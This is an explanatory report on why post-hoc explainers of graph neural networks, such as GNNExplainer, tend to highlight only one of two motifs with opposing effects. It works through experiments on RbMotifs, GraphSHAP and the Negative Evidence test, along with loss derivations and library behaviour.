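# Why post-hoc explainers of graph neural networks often highlight only one of two opposing patterns

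## What does it mean for two patterns in a graph to compete?

A graph is a set of nodes and the edges that connect them. Molecules, social networks and records of bank transfers all have this form, and graph neural networks (GNNs), which take graphs as input, are a standard tool for making predictions about them. The calculation inside a trained GNN is long and hard to interpret, so researchers have developed post-hoc explainers, which mark the nodes or edges that mattered most to a given prediction without changing the model.

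Many predictions depend on motifs, which are small recurring subgraphs such as a ring of six carbon atoms. Two motifs in the same graph can push the output in opposite directions. For example, a polar group raises a molecule's predicted solubility in water, while a large carbon structure lowers it. When a graph contains both, post-hoc explainers often highlight only one.

### From a graph to one number

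*A Gentle Introduction to Graph Neural Networks* (Sanchez-Lengeling, Reif and colleagues, 2021) works through a small chemical task, predicting whether a molecule smells pungent. Each atom is a node and each bond is an edge. Every node starts with a feature vector, a list of numbers that here encodes only the element (carbon, nitrogen, oxygen or fluorine), and every edge has a code for the type of bond. An adjacency matrix records the connections in a square table, with a 1 wherever an edge joins two nodes and a 0 everywhere else.

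A GNN transforms the node vectors by message passing. In each layer, every node collects the current vectors of its neighbours, aggregates them (often by adding them up) and sends the aggregate through a learned function, whose output is the node's new vector. He and Mishne (2025), in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, likewise split each layer into an aggregation and an update. Write $h_v$ for the vector of node $v$ before the layer, $h_v'$ for its vector afterwards, $N_v$ for the set of its neighbours and $U$ for the learned function. If the aggregation is a sum, then

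$$h_v' = U\Big(\sum_{w \in N_v} h_w\Big).$$

Many versions also feed the node's own previous vector into the update. After one layer, a node's vector depends on its immediate neighbours, and after three layers, on everything within three steps. An oxygen atom whose vector at first encoded only its element can therefore end up with a vector that distinguishes oxygen in a nitro group from oxygen in an alcohol. This is how a motif, which consists of several nodes, affects the vector of a single node.

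Smell and solubility are properties of the whole molecule, and molecules differ in size, so the network has to combine a varying number of final node vectors into one vector. This step, called pooling, takes their sum, mean or maximum. A last learned function turns the pooled vector into a single number, the score $z$. In graph regression, the score is the prediction, such as a solubility. In graph classification with two classes, the score goes through the sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into a probability. Large positive scores give probabilities near 1, large negative scores give probabilities near 0, and a score of 0 gives 0.5.

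In the simplest case, two motifs compete in these last steps by adding contributions of opposite sign to the same total, so they offset each other. A score of 1 could be 3 − 2 or 1 − 0, and distinguishing these cases requires information beyond the score.

### What an explainer returns

According to *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (2026), most GNN explainers are post-hoc, deal with a single input graph, and are "factual", meaning that they look for the part of the graph that produces the prediction rather than a change that would overturn it. Some GNNs instead produce explanations as part of their own forward computation, and a few methods describe a model's behaviour in general.

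Post-hoc explainers usually output either attributions or a mask. An attribution is a number on each node or edge that measures its importance for the prediction. *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks* (Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues, 2020) describes attribution as credit assignment, which users typically see as a heatmap drawn over the graph. Attributions may carry a sign, so that +3 on a node means the node raised the output and −2 means it lowered it. A mask is a set of weights between 0 and 1 that determine how much of each node or edge to keep. A hard mask allows only 0 and 1, while a soft mask allows anything in between. Mask weights cannot be negative, so the lowest weight an edge can get is 0, the same value as an edge with no influence.

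Gradient-based explainers compute how fast the output changes when part of the input changes slightly. The basic version, saliency, uses the gradient with respect to a node feature or an edge weight. For edges, He and Mishne attach a weight $\omega_{ij}$ to the edge between nodes $i$ and $j$, set it to 1 for every edge of the original graph, and take $\partial z/\partial \omega_{ij}$ as the attribution. This takes little compute because one backward pass through the network yields all the gradients.

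Perturbation-based explainers alter the graph and record how the output changes. Occlusion, the simplest, deletes a node or an edge, runs the model again, and takes the difference in output. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) instead learns a soft mask. It gives every edge an adjustable number, maps it to a value between 0 and 1 with a sigmoid, and multiplies the edge by the result. It tunes these numbers by gradient descent so that the masked graph still yields the original prediction while the mask stays small.

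Subgraph search looks for one good piece of the graph instead of giving each edge its own number. *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) presents SubgraphX, which considers only connected subgraphs below a size limit. There are far too many to try them all, so SubgraphX prunes the graph node by node, using Monte Carlo tree search to follow the more promising branches. It scores a candidate by its Shapley value, a quantity from game theory that here means the average change in the output when the candidate joins various sets of the other nodes.

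The borders between these families are a matter of judgment. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2020) classes SubgraphX as a perturbation method, while He and Mishne put search methods in their own category. Both also list decomposition methods, which split the output backwards through the layers, and surrogate methods, which fit a simpler model around one input. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (Longa, Azzolin and colleagues, 2023) keeps the 2020 survey's four categories of gradient, perturbation, decomposition and surrogate methods. For competing motifs, it is more useful to group methods by whether they compute a slope, the effect of a change, or a best subgraph.

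In *Measuring What Matters*, Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026) ran eight explainers on ten tasks, producing about two million explanations, and found that none was consistently best. They also note that the literature on attribution heavily favours classification, although regression is routine in practice. This imbalance matters here because opposing influences are hardest to overlook in regression. A molecule's solubility clearly depends on both features that raise it and features that lower it, whereas a class label seems to depend only on whether the graph contains evidence for it.

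### Opposition, redundancy and conjunction

We discuss motifs rather than single atoms because, as Yuan and colleagues argue, subgraphs often determine what a network does, in biochemistry and neurobiology for example, and people understand them more easily than scattered nodes. What counts as a motif depends on the field. Chemistry has a catalogue of functional groups. For data without such a catalogue, *MotifExplainer* (2022) extracts all cycles and treats each leftover edge as a motif.

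Suppose a model's score depends only on whether a graph contains a red motif and whether it contains a blue one. Let $R$ be 1 if the red motif is present and 0 if not, and define $B$ likewise for the blue motif. The model then has only four possible scores, one for each combination of $R$ and $B$, and the relation between the motifs depends on how these scores compare.

| Motifs in the graph | Opposition: $3R - 2B$ | Redundancy: $3\max(R,B)$ | Conjunction: $3RB$ |
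|---|---|---|---|
| red and blue | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| red only | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| blue only | −2 | 3 | 0 |
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two motifs oppose each other when one raises the model's output and the other lowers it. Solubility is a chemical example. *Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Structure-aware Interaction Index* (2024) gives a synthetic one, in which a GNN has to distinguish graphs with a "house" (a five-node motif shaped like a square with a roof) from graphs with a 3 × 3 grid. One of the graphs contains both a grid and a five-node cycle, which may mislead the model because the outline of a house is also a five-node cycle.

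When two motifs are redundant, either one is enough. For example, if a molecule has two benzene rings, Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues accept attributions to the first, the second or both as correct on a benzene-detection task. *GNNInterpreter* (2022) describes how comparing an explanation with only one of several valid answers can make a good explainer look weak. It calls this the "redundant evidence pitfall", a term it takes from earlier work by Faber and colleagues.

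In a conjunction, neither motif has any effect without the other. The same attribution benchmark includes such tasks, for example deciding whether a molecule contains both a fluoride group and a carbonyl group. The dataset for this task has 1,200 molecules for each of the four combinations in the table above. It is balanced because, if carbonyl groups appeared only with fluoride, a network could get every label right from the carbonyl group alone, leaving no conjunction to explain. Ying and colleagues mention a purely structural case, in which an edge matters only if another path completes a cycle with it.

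Removing motifs from the graph that has both tells the relations apart. With opposition, deleting red lowers the score by 3 and deleting blue raises it by 2. With redundancy, deleting either one changes nothing, although deleting both costs 3. With conjunction, deleting either one costs the full 3, so the separate losses add up to 6, twice the score there was to lose. One number captures this. Call it the interaction:

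$$I = z(\text{both}) - z(\text{red}) - z(\text{blue}) + z(\text{neither}).$$

It comes to −3 for redundancy, +3 for conjunction, and 1 − 3 + 2 + 0 = 0 for opposition.

When two motifs are redundant or jointly required, the effect of each depends on whether the other is present, so reasonable people can defend different ways of dividing credit between them. Purely opposing motifs don't raise this problem because their effects don't interact. Red adds 3 to the output and blue subtracts 2, whatever else the graph contains. So when an explainer shows only one of them, it can't be because the right answer was ambiguous. Pointing at one of two benzene rings is a good explanation of "contains benzene", but pointing at one of two opposing motifs leaves out something that changed the output.

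Real models mix these relations. The parts of a motif usually form a conjunction. *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the nitro group, which contributes more as a whole than the sum of its bonds' separate contributions. That whole group can also oppose another group elsewhere in the molecule. From here on, this report discusses opposition between whole motifs.

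### The running example

The opposition column of the table will serve as the running example. Its score is

$$z = 3R - 2B.$$

The colours come from RbMotifs, a synthetic regression dataset from *MEGAN* (Teufel, Torresi and colleagues, 2022). Each red motif adds a constant to a graph's target value, and each blue motif subtracts a constant. The weights 3 and −2 are made up to keep the arithmetic easy.

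A GNN can compute this score without any trickery. Suppose message passing leaves a 1 in the first entry of one node's vector for a red motif, a 1 in the second entry of one node's vector for a blue motif, and zeros everywhere else. Sum pooling then gives the vector $(R, B)$, and the last layer multiplies its entries by 3 and −2 and adds them. (This assumes at most one motif of each colour. With sum pooling a second red motif would add another 3; with max pooling it would add nothing, and the two red motifs would be redundant. So redundancy can be a product of the architecture as much as of the task.)

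Read as a regression model, the example predicts $z$ directly. Read as a classifier, it predicts the probability $\sigma(z)$ of a positive class:

| Motifs in the graph | Score $z$ | Probability $\sigma(z)$ |
|---|---|---|
| red and blue | 1 | 0.73 |
| red only | 3 | 0.95 |
| blue only | −2 | 0.12 |
| neither | 0 | 0.50 |

For the graph with both motifs, a complete explanation of the prediction includes red's contribution of +3, blue's contribution of −2, and the net of 1. An explanation that highlights only one of the motifs is one-sided.

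It is better to state the contributions as changes in the score than as changes in probability. Adding the red motif to an empty graph raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.95, a gain of 0.45. Adding it to a graph that already has the blue motif raises the probability from 0.12 to 0.73, a gain of 0.61. Red adds the same amount to the score both times, but the sigmoid is steeper in the middle than at the ends. The interaction is therefore about 0.16 when computed on probabilities, instead of 0 when computed on scores, so the output function alone makes a purely additive model look slightly conjunctive.

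Whether a motif is "supporting" or "opposing" depends on which class is being explained. For the graph with both motifs, the model favours the positive class at 0.73, so red is the supporting motif and blue the opposing motif. If we ask instead why the model gave the negative class as much as 0.27, the roles swap, although the model's values of +3 for red and −2 for blue stay the same. In a graph with only the blue motif, the predicted class is negative, so blue is the supporting motif. He and Mishne use this symmetry in their proofs, where they assume a positive prediction and flip the sign of the output whenever it is negative.

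Regression has no predicted class for a pattern to support, so "up" and "down" need a reference value. Teufel and colleagues usually use the average target value in the training data. In the running example, the natural choice is 0, the score of a graph with neither motif. A prediction of 1 is then a small increase, because one motif raises the score by more than 1 and the other cancels most of that rise.

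## What have experiments found when both patterns are present?

While testing MEGAN, a GNN that produces explanations as part of its own computation, Teufel and colleagues observed that post-hoc explainers tend to show only one of two opposing motifs. They ran the experiment twice, for a 2022 workshop paper and for the 2023 conference version, and the results differ enough to consider separately.

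### The RbMotifs dataset

RbMotifs consists of 5,000 random graphs with 10 to 40 nodes. Every node has one of seven colours, encoded as RGB values. The generator plants up to two motifs in each graph, chosen from two made mostly of red nodes and two made mostly of blue nodes. A graph's target value is the sum of its motifs' values, positive for red and negative for blue, plus a random number between −0.5 and 0.5. A graph with two motifs can have any combination, so only some of these graphs contain an opposing pair.

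*Global Concept Explanations for Graphs by Contrastive Learning* (Teufel and Friederich, 2024) used a later version of the dataset with 10,000 graphs and gave some of the motif values. A blue-green triangle adds −1 to the target and a blue-yellow star adds −2, so a graph with both has a target of −3. The red triangle and red star are probably worth +1 and +2, since the original generator limits targets to the range from −3 to 3. If so, a red triangle and a blue triangle cancel, and a graph with just these two motifs has the same target, apart from noise, as a graph with none.

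A synthetic dataset like this is useful because the right answer for the task is known in advance, but a trained network may not solve the task in the intended way.

### Six sets of explanations

For the conference version, Teufel and colleagues trained a three-layer GATv2, a type of GNN that learns how much weight each node should give each neighbour. They explained its predictions with gradients and with GNNExplainer, and repeated the whole experiment 25 times. They also tested an original and a fixed version of GNES, a method that uses explanation supervision, which means training a network on reference explanations as well as target values. Finally, they tested MEGAN restricted to a single explanation, with one importance value between 0 and 1 for each node and edge, and trained it with and without explanation supervision.

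Each graph had a single reference explanation containing all its motifs, both red and blue, so an explainer that leaves out an opposing motif loses points. The score was the AUC (area under the ROC curve), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen motif node gets a higher attribution than a randomly chosen node outside the motifs, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The edge AUC is defined the same way for edges.

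| Explanation | Supervised | Node AUC | Edge AUC | Share of graph highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | no | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| GNNExplainer | no | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| GNES, original | yes | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| GNES, fixed | yes | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| MEGAN, one channel | no | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.14 |
| MEGAN, one channel | yes | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.18 |

Teufel and colleagues then looked at individual explanations. They report that when a graph contained motifs with opposing influence, single-explanation methods often, but not always, highlighted one and missed the other. In one example graph, GNNExplainer highlighted only the positive motif. The team believes this tendency contributes to the lower accuracy scores.

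That claim is modest, and the evidence for it is thin. The paper gives one picture and no count of how many opposing pairs the explainers split. It also doesn't break the AUC down by whether a graph contains an opposing pair, which would have been the obvious test. The word "often" doesn't distinguish between the methods either, although gradients and GNNExplainer work very differently and there is no reason to expect them to fail equally often.

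### How much of the error could one-sidedness explain?

The AUC does allow a rough check. Suppose an explainer highlights a fraction $f$ of the motif nodes, gives the remaining motif nodes the same low value as the background, and makes no other mistakes. The highlighted nodes outrank every background node and the others tie with them, so

$$\text{AUC} = f + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-f) = \tfrac{1}{2}(1+f).$$

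If a graph contains two opposing motifs of equal size, an explainer that highlights all of one and nothing else has $f = 1/2$ and an AUC of 0.75. RbMotifs also has graphs with a single motif or two motifs of the same colour, on which this explainer would score perfectly. Its overall AUC on RbMotifs should therefore be above 0.75.

GNNExplainer got AUCs of 0.70 for nodes and 0.52 for edges, the latter barely better than guessing. One-sidedness alone can't account for scores that low, so GNNExplainer must have made other errors too. This is compatible with the authors' belief that one-sidedness "contributes" to the low scores. But it means the AUCs are poor evidence for one-sidedness, since a method that highlights more or less arbitrary edges would also produce them.

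The supervised MEGAN model highlights nearly every motif of both colours, even though it has a single unsigned channel, the format that is supposed to cause trouble. So a mask with values between 0 and 1 can highlight two opposing motifs. But it can't show which of them raised the output and which lowered it, as Teufel and colleagues stress.

A tight limit on size doesn't look like the explanation either. Supervised MEGAN highlighted 18% of the graph on average, which should be close to the true share of the motifs given how accurate it was. GNNExplainer highlighted 22%. On average it had space for everything in the reference explanation and spent some of that space on the background instead. (These are averages over many graphs, so in a particular graph the size penalty may still have pushed a motif out.)

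### The earlier version of the experiment

Teufel and colleagues put the claim more strongly in the workshop paper. They wrote that with two opposing motifs, explanations from GNNExplainer and the unsupervised single-channel MEGAN "usually focus only on either of the motifs". Only supervised MEGAN highlighted both. Since MEGAN isn't a post-hoc explainer, the problem may affect unsigned single explanations in general, with post-hoc methods as the most common case.

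This version used a simpler network (a three-layer graph convolutional network, or GCN) and 50 repetitions. GNNExplainer ran for 100 optimisation steps per graph, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight of 0.1 on the penalty that keeps the mask small. The explainer's median AUC was 0.76 for both nodes and edges.

The GCN was not a good model. Its median r², the share of the variation in target values that its predictions account for, was 0.62, compared with an average of 0.89 for the later GATv2 network. A network that weak may never have learned one of the motifs, in which case an explanation that omits the motif is correct. Comparison with the reference explanation can't rule this out, because the reference shows only what the generator used, not what the model uses.

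GNNExplainer's fidelity scores also make it hard to draw conclusions from which motif its explanations covered. Teufel and colleagues computed fidelity by setting the features of the highlighted nodes and edges to zero and measuring how far the prediction moved. The median change was 0.14 for GNNExplainer and 0.33 for randomly chosen parts of the same size, so the parts GNNExplainer highlighted affected the GCN's prediction less than random ones did.

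The conference version is better on both counts. GNNExplainer's selections moved the prediction by 0.78 more than random selections did, and an r² of 0.89 makes it unlikely, though not impossible, that the network ignored an entire colour. A network that recognised only red motifs could predict a below-average target for any graph without them, which would be roughly right for a fair number of blue graphs. Deleting each motif in turn and rerunning the network would settle the question for any given graph, but the published comparison relies on the reference motifs.

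GNNExplainer's edge AUC also fell from 0.76 to 0.52 between the two versions, which is odd because the network it was explaining became much more accurate. The network had changed, and the explainer's settings may have too. Either way, such a large change on the same kind of data is a reason not to rely on any one of these numbers.

### Solubility

Teufel and colleagues also tested real molecules from AqSolDB, a collection of roughly 10,000 compounds with measured water solubility. They trained a GATv2 network and a MEGAN model, which both reached an r² of 0.93, and compared GNNExplainer's explanations of the GATv2 network with MEGAN's own explanations. MEGAN's two channels separated carbon structures from polar groups much as a chemist would.

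For solubility, the example that best motivates the problem, Teufel and colleagues report that GNNExplainer's explanations showed no discernible pattern. This is a different failure from consistently highlighting only the polar groups or only the carbon. The claim that explainers miss one of two opposing motifs comes from the coloured graphs.

### GraphSHAP and its six motifs

*Explaining Identity-aware Graph Classifiers through the Language of Motifs* (Perotti, Bajardi and colleagues, 2022) introduced GraphSHAP, which explains a classifier's output in terms of motifs chosen by the user. It gives each motif a signed score based on Shapley values. A positive score means that the motif pushes the classifier towards class 1, and a negative score towards class 0.

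One experiment tested GraphSHAP on 500 synthetic graphs, 250 per class, all with the same 100 nodes. Each node represents the same entity in every graph, as in brain scans where each node is a particular region, and a motif is a specific set of connections between specific nodes. The dataset had six motifs of ten edges each, three associated with each class. One was a control with no predictive value. The generator inserted or deleted the other five with probabilities from 0.15 to 0.75, so some were much more predictive than others. A GNN trained on these graphs reached 79% accuracy. GraphSHAP's average scores for the six motifs had the correct signs and were larger in magnitude for the more predictive motifs.

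Perotti and colleagues then ran GNNExplainer and SubgraphX on the same classifier. Neither method scores motifs, so they averaged GNNExplainer's mask over each motif's edges and measured how much the single set of nodes returned by SubgraphX overlapped with each of the six motifs. They note that GNNExplainer can "by construction" identify only edges with a positive impact on the classification. Neither method separated the frequently inserted motifs from the rare ones or gave any importance to the absence of edges.

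This result resembles what Teufel and colleagues saw but doesn't independently confirm it, because the dataset contains practically no graphs with two complete opposing motifs. The generator adds a motif only to graphs of the motif's own class and deletes it from graphs of the other class, so a class 1 graph can contain a complete class 0 motif only by accident. Any two nodes are connected with probability 0.2, so the chance that all ten edges of a motif appear by accident is $0.2^{10}$, or about one in ten million.

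The comparison therefore reflects what the two explainers can express. A method that outputs no negative values will correlate poorly with a signed score, whatever it highlights. This limitation would matter for opposing motifs, but the experiment doesn't show that either explainer omitted a motif that was present. The failure to separate strong clues from weak ones is a more general weakness that isn't specific to opposing motifs.

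The second experiment, on brain scans, contains an unusual opposing pair, in which both patterns are missing motifs. A classifier had labelled a patient as autistic. According to GraphSHAP, the absence of one motif contributed to this label, while the absence of another counted strongly against it. GNNExplainer couldn't have shown either influence because it assigns weights only to edges that exist.

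### Has anyone measured it since?

Experiments apparently haven't measured how often explainers highlight only one pattern when both are present. The closest later work either uses a much simpler setting or doesn't compare explainers on opposing motifs.

He, Mishne and colleagues reran an experiment called Negative Evidence, in which a one-layer network compares how many red and blue neighbours a node has. They found that GNNExplainer gave the opposing edges an attribution of zero. This is a clear case of the effect, because a network this simple certainly uses both colours. However, the experiment involves single edges rather than motifs, and only one test graph.

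Teufel and Friederich used RbMotifs again in 2024 but trained only MEGAN models on it. They cite the original paper for the claim that other attribution methods fail to capture the polarity of the motifs, so their study adds no new evidence about post-hoc explainers.

Two papers from 2026 leave this question unanswered. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) compares four explainers, including GNNExplainer, on synthetic graphs where the GNN classifies every test case correctly, which removes the concern that the model was badly trained. But the planted signals are isolated nodes, hubs, pathways and cascades, which differ in shape, not in the direction of their effect.

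*A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) presents APEX, a method with signed attributions, and its examples contain a lot of opposing evidence. For instance, in sentences that the model classified as positive, "buoyant" and "heart" get positive attributions and "tragedy" gets a negative one. These examples suggest that opposition within a single input is common in ordinary data, but they don't establish how often an unsigned method misses it.

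The missing measurement wouldn't be hard to make, because RbMotifs already contains graphs with exactly one red and one blue motif. One could keep those where deleting either motif moves the trained network's output in the expected direction, run each explainer on them, and count how often it ranks both motifs, only the red, only the blue, or neither above the background. GNNExplainer's near-random edge scores suggest that the last category could be large.

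## Why do explainers that learn a mask or search for a subgraph drop the opposing pattern?

In classification, these methods drop the opposing pattern mostly because of what they optimise. GNNExplainer searches for the part of the graph that makes the model most confident in its predicted class. An opposing motif lowers that confidence, so the best mask leaves it out. SubgraphX uses a different score with much the same effect. The explanation is less clear for regression, because the mask has to reproduce a number rather than push the output as high as possible.

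### GNNExplainer's objective

Ying and colleagues start from mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. Let $Y$ be the label, with the probabilities that the model assigns to each class, and let $G_S$ be a candidate subgraph. GNNExplainer tries to maximise

$$MI(Y, G_S) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G_S),$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 for a certain outcome and highest when all classes are equally likely. (The full method also selects node features.) The trained model doesn't change, so $H(Y)$ is constant. What remains is to minimise $H(Y \mid G_S)$, the uncertainty in the model's output when its input is only the subgraph.

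Keeping an opposing motif already makes an explanation worse by this standard. In the running example, where the score is $z = 3R - 2B$, the full graph has a probability of 0.73 for the positive class and an entropy of 0.58. The red motif alone gives 0.95 and an entropy of 0.19. The blue motif alone gives 0.12 and an entropy of 0.37, so even a subgraph that leads to the wrong class has lower entropy than the full graph.

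GNNExplainer doesn't optimise this quantity directly, because the number of subgraphs grows exponentially with the size of the graph. Ying and colleagues make three changes:

- They give each edge its own probability of being in the subgraph, independent of the others.
- They run the network once on the average graph, where each edge has its probability as a weight, instead of on many sampled subgraphs. This shortcut relies on a convexity assumption that neural networks don't satisfy, as they acknowledge, but they found that it often works well.
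- They replace the entropy with a cross-entropy, $-\log P(\hat{y} \mid \text{masked graph})$, where $\hat{y}$ is the class the model predicted for the full graph. A subgraph that leads to the wrong class now gets a high loss.

The remaining terms of the objective are two penalties. The size penalty is proportional to the sum of the mask values. The entropy penalty pushes each mask value towards 0 or 1, because it is largest at 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1. In PyTorch Geometric, a widely used library for GNNs, the default weights are 0.005 per edge for size and 1 for the average entropy.

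This loss uses only the class label from the original prediction, not the probability of 0.73. A mask that raises the probability to 0.95 therefore gets a lower loss than one that reproduces the 0.73 exactly.

### Classification

Let $r$ and $b$ be the mask values on the red and blue motifs, and assume that each one scales its motif's contribution. The masked score is then $3r - 2b$, and without penalties the loss is

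$$L = -\log \sigma(3r - 2b).$$

Its derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r} = -3\,(1-\sigma(3r-2b)), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = 2\,(1-\sigma(3r-2b)).$$

The first is always negative and the second always positive. Raising $r$ or lowering $b$ therefore always reduces the objective, so the minimum is at $r = 1$, $b = 0$.

Hard masks lead to the same choice. The table gives the loss for each of the four options and the squared error for regression.

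| Motifs kept | Masked score | Classification loss $-\log\sigma(z)$ | Regression loss $(z-1)^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| red and blue | 1 | 0.31 | 0 |
| red only | 3 | 0.05 | 4 |
| blue only | −2 | 2.13 | 9 |
| neither | 0 | 0.69 | 1 |

The red motif alone scores best on classification even before any size penalty is applied, so allowing a larger explanation or removing the penalty wouldn't make the explainer include the blue motif.

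He, Rafiey, Mishne and Wang prove two general results of this kind, both for two-class problems and assuming a positive prediction. Their Proposition 4.1 covers a network with one linear layer, which classifies a node by adding up contributions from its neighbours. The mutual information is highest when the subgraph contains exactly the neighbours with positive contributions, because $\log \sigma$ rises with the score, and the score is a sum that is largest when it includes every positive term and no negative ones.

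Proposition 4.2 covers networks with any number of layers, but only one edge at a time. Let $\omega$ be an edge's mask value and $z$ the score. If $\partial z/\partial \omega$ is positive for every $\omega$ between 0 and 1, the best value is $\omega = 1$. If the derivative is negative throughout, the best value is $\omega = 0$. Only the sign matters, so an edge that barely raises the score gets the same mask value of 1 as an edge that decides the prediction.

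He and colleagues also work out that the size penalty adds the same constant to every edge's gradient, so it pushes all mask values down equally. The entropy penalty has no effect at 0.5, the average starting mask value, but it speeds up any movement away from that point. Once an opposing edge's mask value starts to fall, both penalties therefore push it further towards 0.

With default settings, though, the mask often won't get that far. PyTorch Geometric runs 100 steps of the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.01, so the number underlying each edge's mask value changes by roughly 0.01 per step, or about 1 in total. That is enough to move a mask value from 0.5 to about 0.73 or 0.27. The supporting motif still ranks above the opposing one, but the contrast is weaker than in theory.

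A motif also consists of several edges, and a network may recognise it only when all of them are strong. When every edge's mask value is near 0.5, the network may recognise neither motif. The gradients for both are then zero, and the size penalty lowers all their edges. PyTorch Geometric also sets an edge's final mask value to 0 if its gradient was exactly zero in the first step. Wide networks probably have few gradients of exactly zero, but GNNExplainer could still miss both motifs this way. Missing both would fit its poor scores on RbMotifs better than missing only one.

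Ying and colleagues note that the explanation for a whole-graph prediction, unlike one for a node prediction, needn't be connected. For chemistry, they suggest extracting the largest connected component when users expect a single functional group. If a mask contained two separate motifs, this step would delete one of them.

### Regression

A natural loss for regression is the squared difference between the masked score and the original prediction. For the running example this is

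$$L = (3r - 2b - 1)^2.$$

It is zero wherever $3r - 2b = 1$, a line from $r = 1/3$, $b = 0$ to $r = 1$, $b = 1$. The complete explanation is on the line, and so are infinitely many others that reproduce the prediction equally well.

A small size penalty breaks the tie. On the line, $r + b = (1 + 5b)/3$, which is smallest at $b = 0$. The mask therefore drops the blue motif and gives the red one a weight of about 1/3, which reproduces the output $3 - 2 = 1$ as $1/3 \times 3$.

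The entropy penalty complicates this, because a value of 1/3 is far from both 0 and 1. In a graph that consists only of the two motifs, with five edges each, the complete mask is better overall under PyTorch Geometric's default weights. Its penalty is 0.05, all of it for size, while the one-sided mask has a penalty of about 0.33, nearly all of it for entropy.

Gradient descent may still miss the complete explanation. If both mask values start at 0.5, the masked score is 0.5, which is too low. Raising $r$ and lowering $b$ both increase the score, so the mask reaches the line near $r = 0.6$, $b = 0.4$. From there, both penalties push it down the line to $b = 0$. With the entropy penalty alone, however, the mask moves the other way, to the complete explanation, if it reaches the line above roughly $b = 0.42$. Since that threshold is close to 0.4 and the starting values are random, GNNExplainer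 could give a one-sided explanation on one run and a complete one on the next. This would fit the remark by Teufel and colleagues that explainers "often, but not always" missed a motif, but it is a guess from a toy calculation.

Hard masks behave quite differently. In the table above, keeping both motifs gives an error of 0, keeping neither gives 1, and keeping only red gives 4. Keeping only red is therefore never the best choice, whatever the size penalty. If the penalty is $\lambda$ per motif, keeping both is best for $\lambda < 0.5$ and keeping neither is best above that. If the mask can hold at most one motif, the empty mask is still best.

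More generally, suppose red adds $a$ and blue subtracts $c$. With a hard mask and squared error, dropping only blue adds an error of $c^2$ and removes a size penalty of $\lambda$. The explainer therefore keeps red alone only if $c^2 < \lambda$ and red alone also has a lower loss than the empty mask, so a hard mask can drop an opposing motif only when that motif is weak. In regression, a soft mask can also drop a strong opposing motif, because it can reproduce that motif's effect by reducing the weight of the supporting one.

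When the two effects cancel exactly, the empty mask is best for both soft and hard masks. If the red motif adds 3 and the blue motif subtracts 3, the prediction equals that of a graph with neither motif, so an empty mask reproduces it and incurs no penalty. A chemist would see a blank explanation for a molecule with two motifs that strongly influence the prediction.

### What the software computes

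Ying and colleagues define their loss for class labels, so the loss used to explain a regression model depends on the software. PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.algorithm.base* uses mean squared error for regression and cross-entropy for classification. The user has to declare the type of task, and the derivation above applies if they declare regression.

The library DGL has no such option. In DGL's *Torch Module for GNNExplainer*, the loss is always the negative log-probability of the top class, computed with a softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities that sum to 1. A regression model with a single output produces only one score, so its "probability" is always 1 and the loss is always 0. The mask then depends only on the penalties and the random starting values, not on the model, yet the code runs without an error.

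One user raised this gap in a DGL forum thread, *GNN Explainer for Regression Task*, and the answer was to replace the first term of the loss, for example with mean squared error. *RegExplainer* (2023) also notes that cross-entropy is hard to apply to continuous targets, and uses a contrastive loss instead. A paper that reports GNNExplainer results on a regression task should state its loss, because the loss determines whether the explanation is one-sided, complete or meaningless.

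### The Negative Evidence experiment

In *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) devised the cleanest test of the classification argument, an experiment they named "negative evidence". According to He and colleagues, Faber's team observed that GNNExplainer can't distinguish negative evidence from irrelevant evidence.

He and colleagues reran it with four training graphs and one test graph, each with 10 red, 10 blue and 1,980 grey nodes. The network that compares a node's red and blue neighbours has one linear layer, which sums over neighbours with no bias terms, and it reached perfect accuracy. This is the setting of Proposition 4.1. When the network classifies a node as "more red", edges to red neighbours support that classification, edges to blue neighbours oppose it, and grey neighbours don't matter.

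The team compared GNNExplainer's masks with a simple rule that gives an edge a 1 if its gradient is above a small threshold and a 0 otherwise. They measured agreement by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two masks are proportional to each other and 0 when they have no edges in common. The similarity averaged 0.9979 over the nodes of the test graph. GNNExplainer used many passes through the network, possibly hundreds, to produce nearly the same masks as a single gradient computation.

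The blue edges ended at 0, as predicted, and so did the grey ones, for a different reason. A grey edge has a gradient close to zero, so on its own it would stay near its starting value of about 0.5. The size penalty is what pushes it down. Without that penalty the mask would have three levels, with red edges near 1, grey edges near 0.5 and blue edges near 0, and a careful reader could pick out the opposing evidence. The penalty that makes the explanation tidy also removes this distinction. (GNNExplainer does highlight the blue edges if the user asks about the opposite class.)

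He and colleagues also tried a version with red, blue and green nodes and one score per class. In this version, a blue neighbour no longer has a negative gradient for the red class, because the network can count each colour separately. GNNExplainer's masks matched the positive-gradient edges just as closely, at 0.9977. This makes sense because a blue neighbour still raises the blue score, which lowers the probability of red. Removing opposing evidence can therefore lower the loss even if that evidence never lowers the predicted class's own score.

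### Where the proof stops applying

The agreement is weaker for deeper networks. When He and colleagues trained a four-layer network to predict how far a node is from the nearest infected node, the similarity between GNNExplainer and the positive-gradient rule fell to 0.85, which is still high. Proposition 4.2 covers only edges whose gradient keeps the same sign for every mask value.

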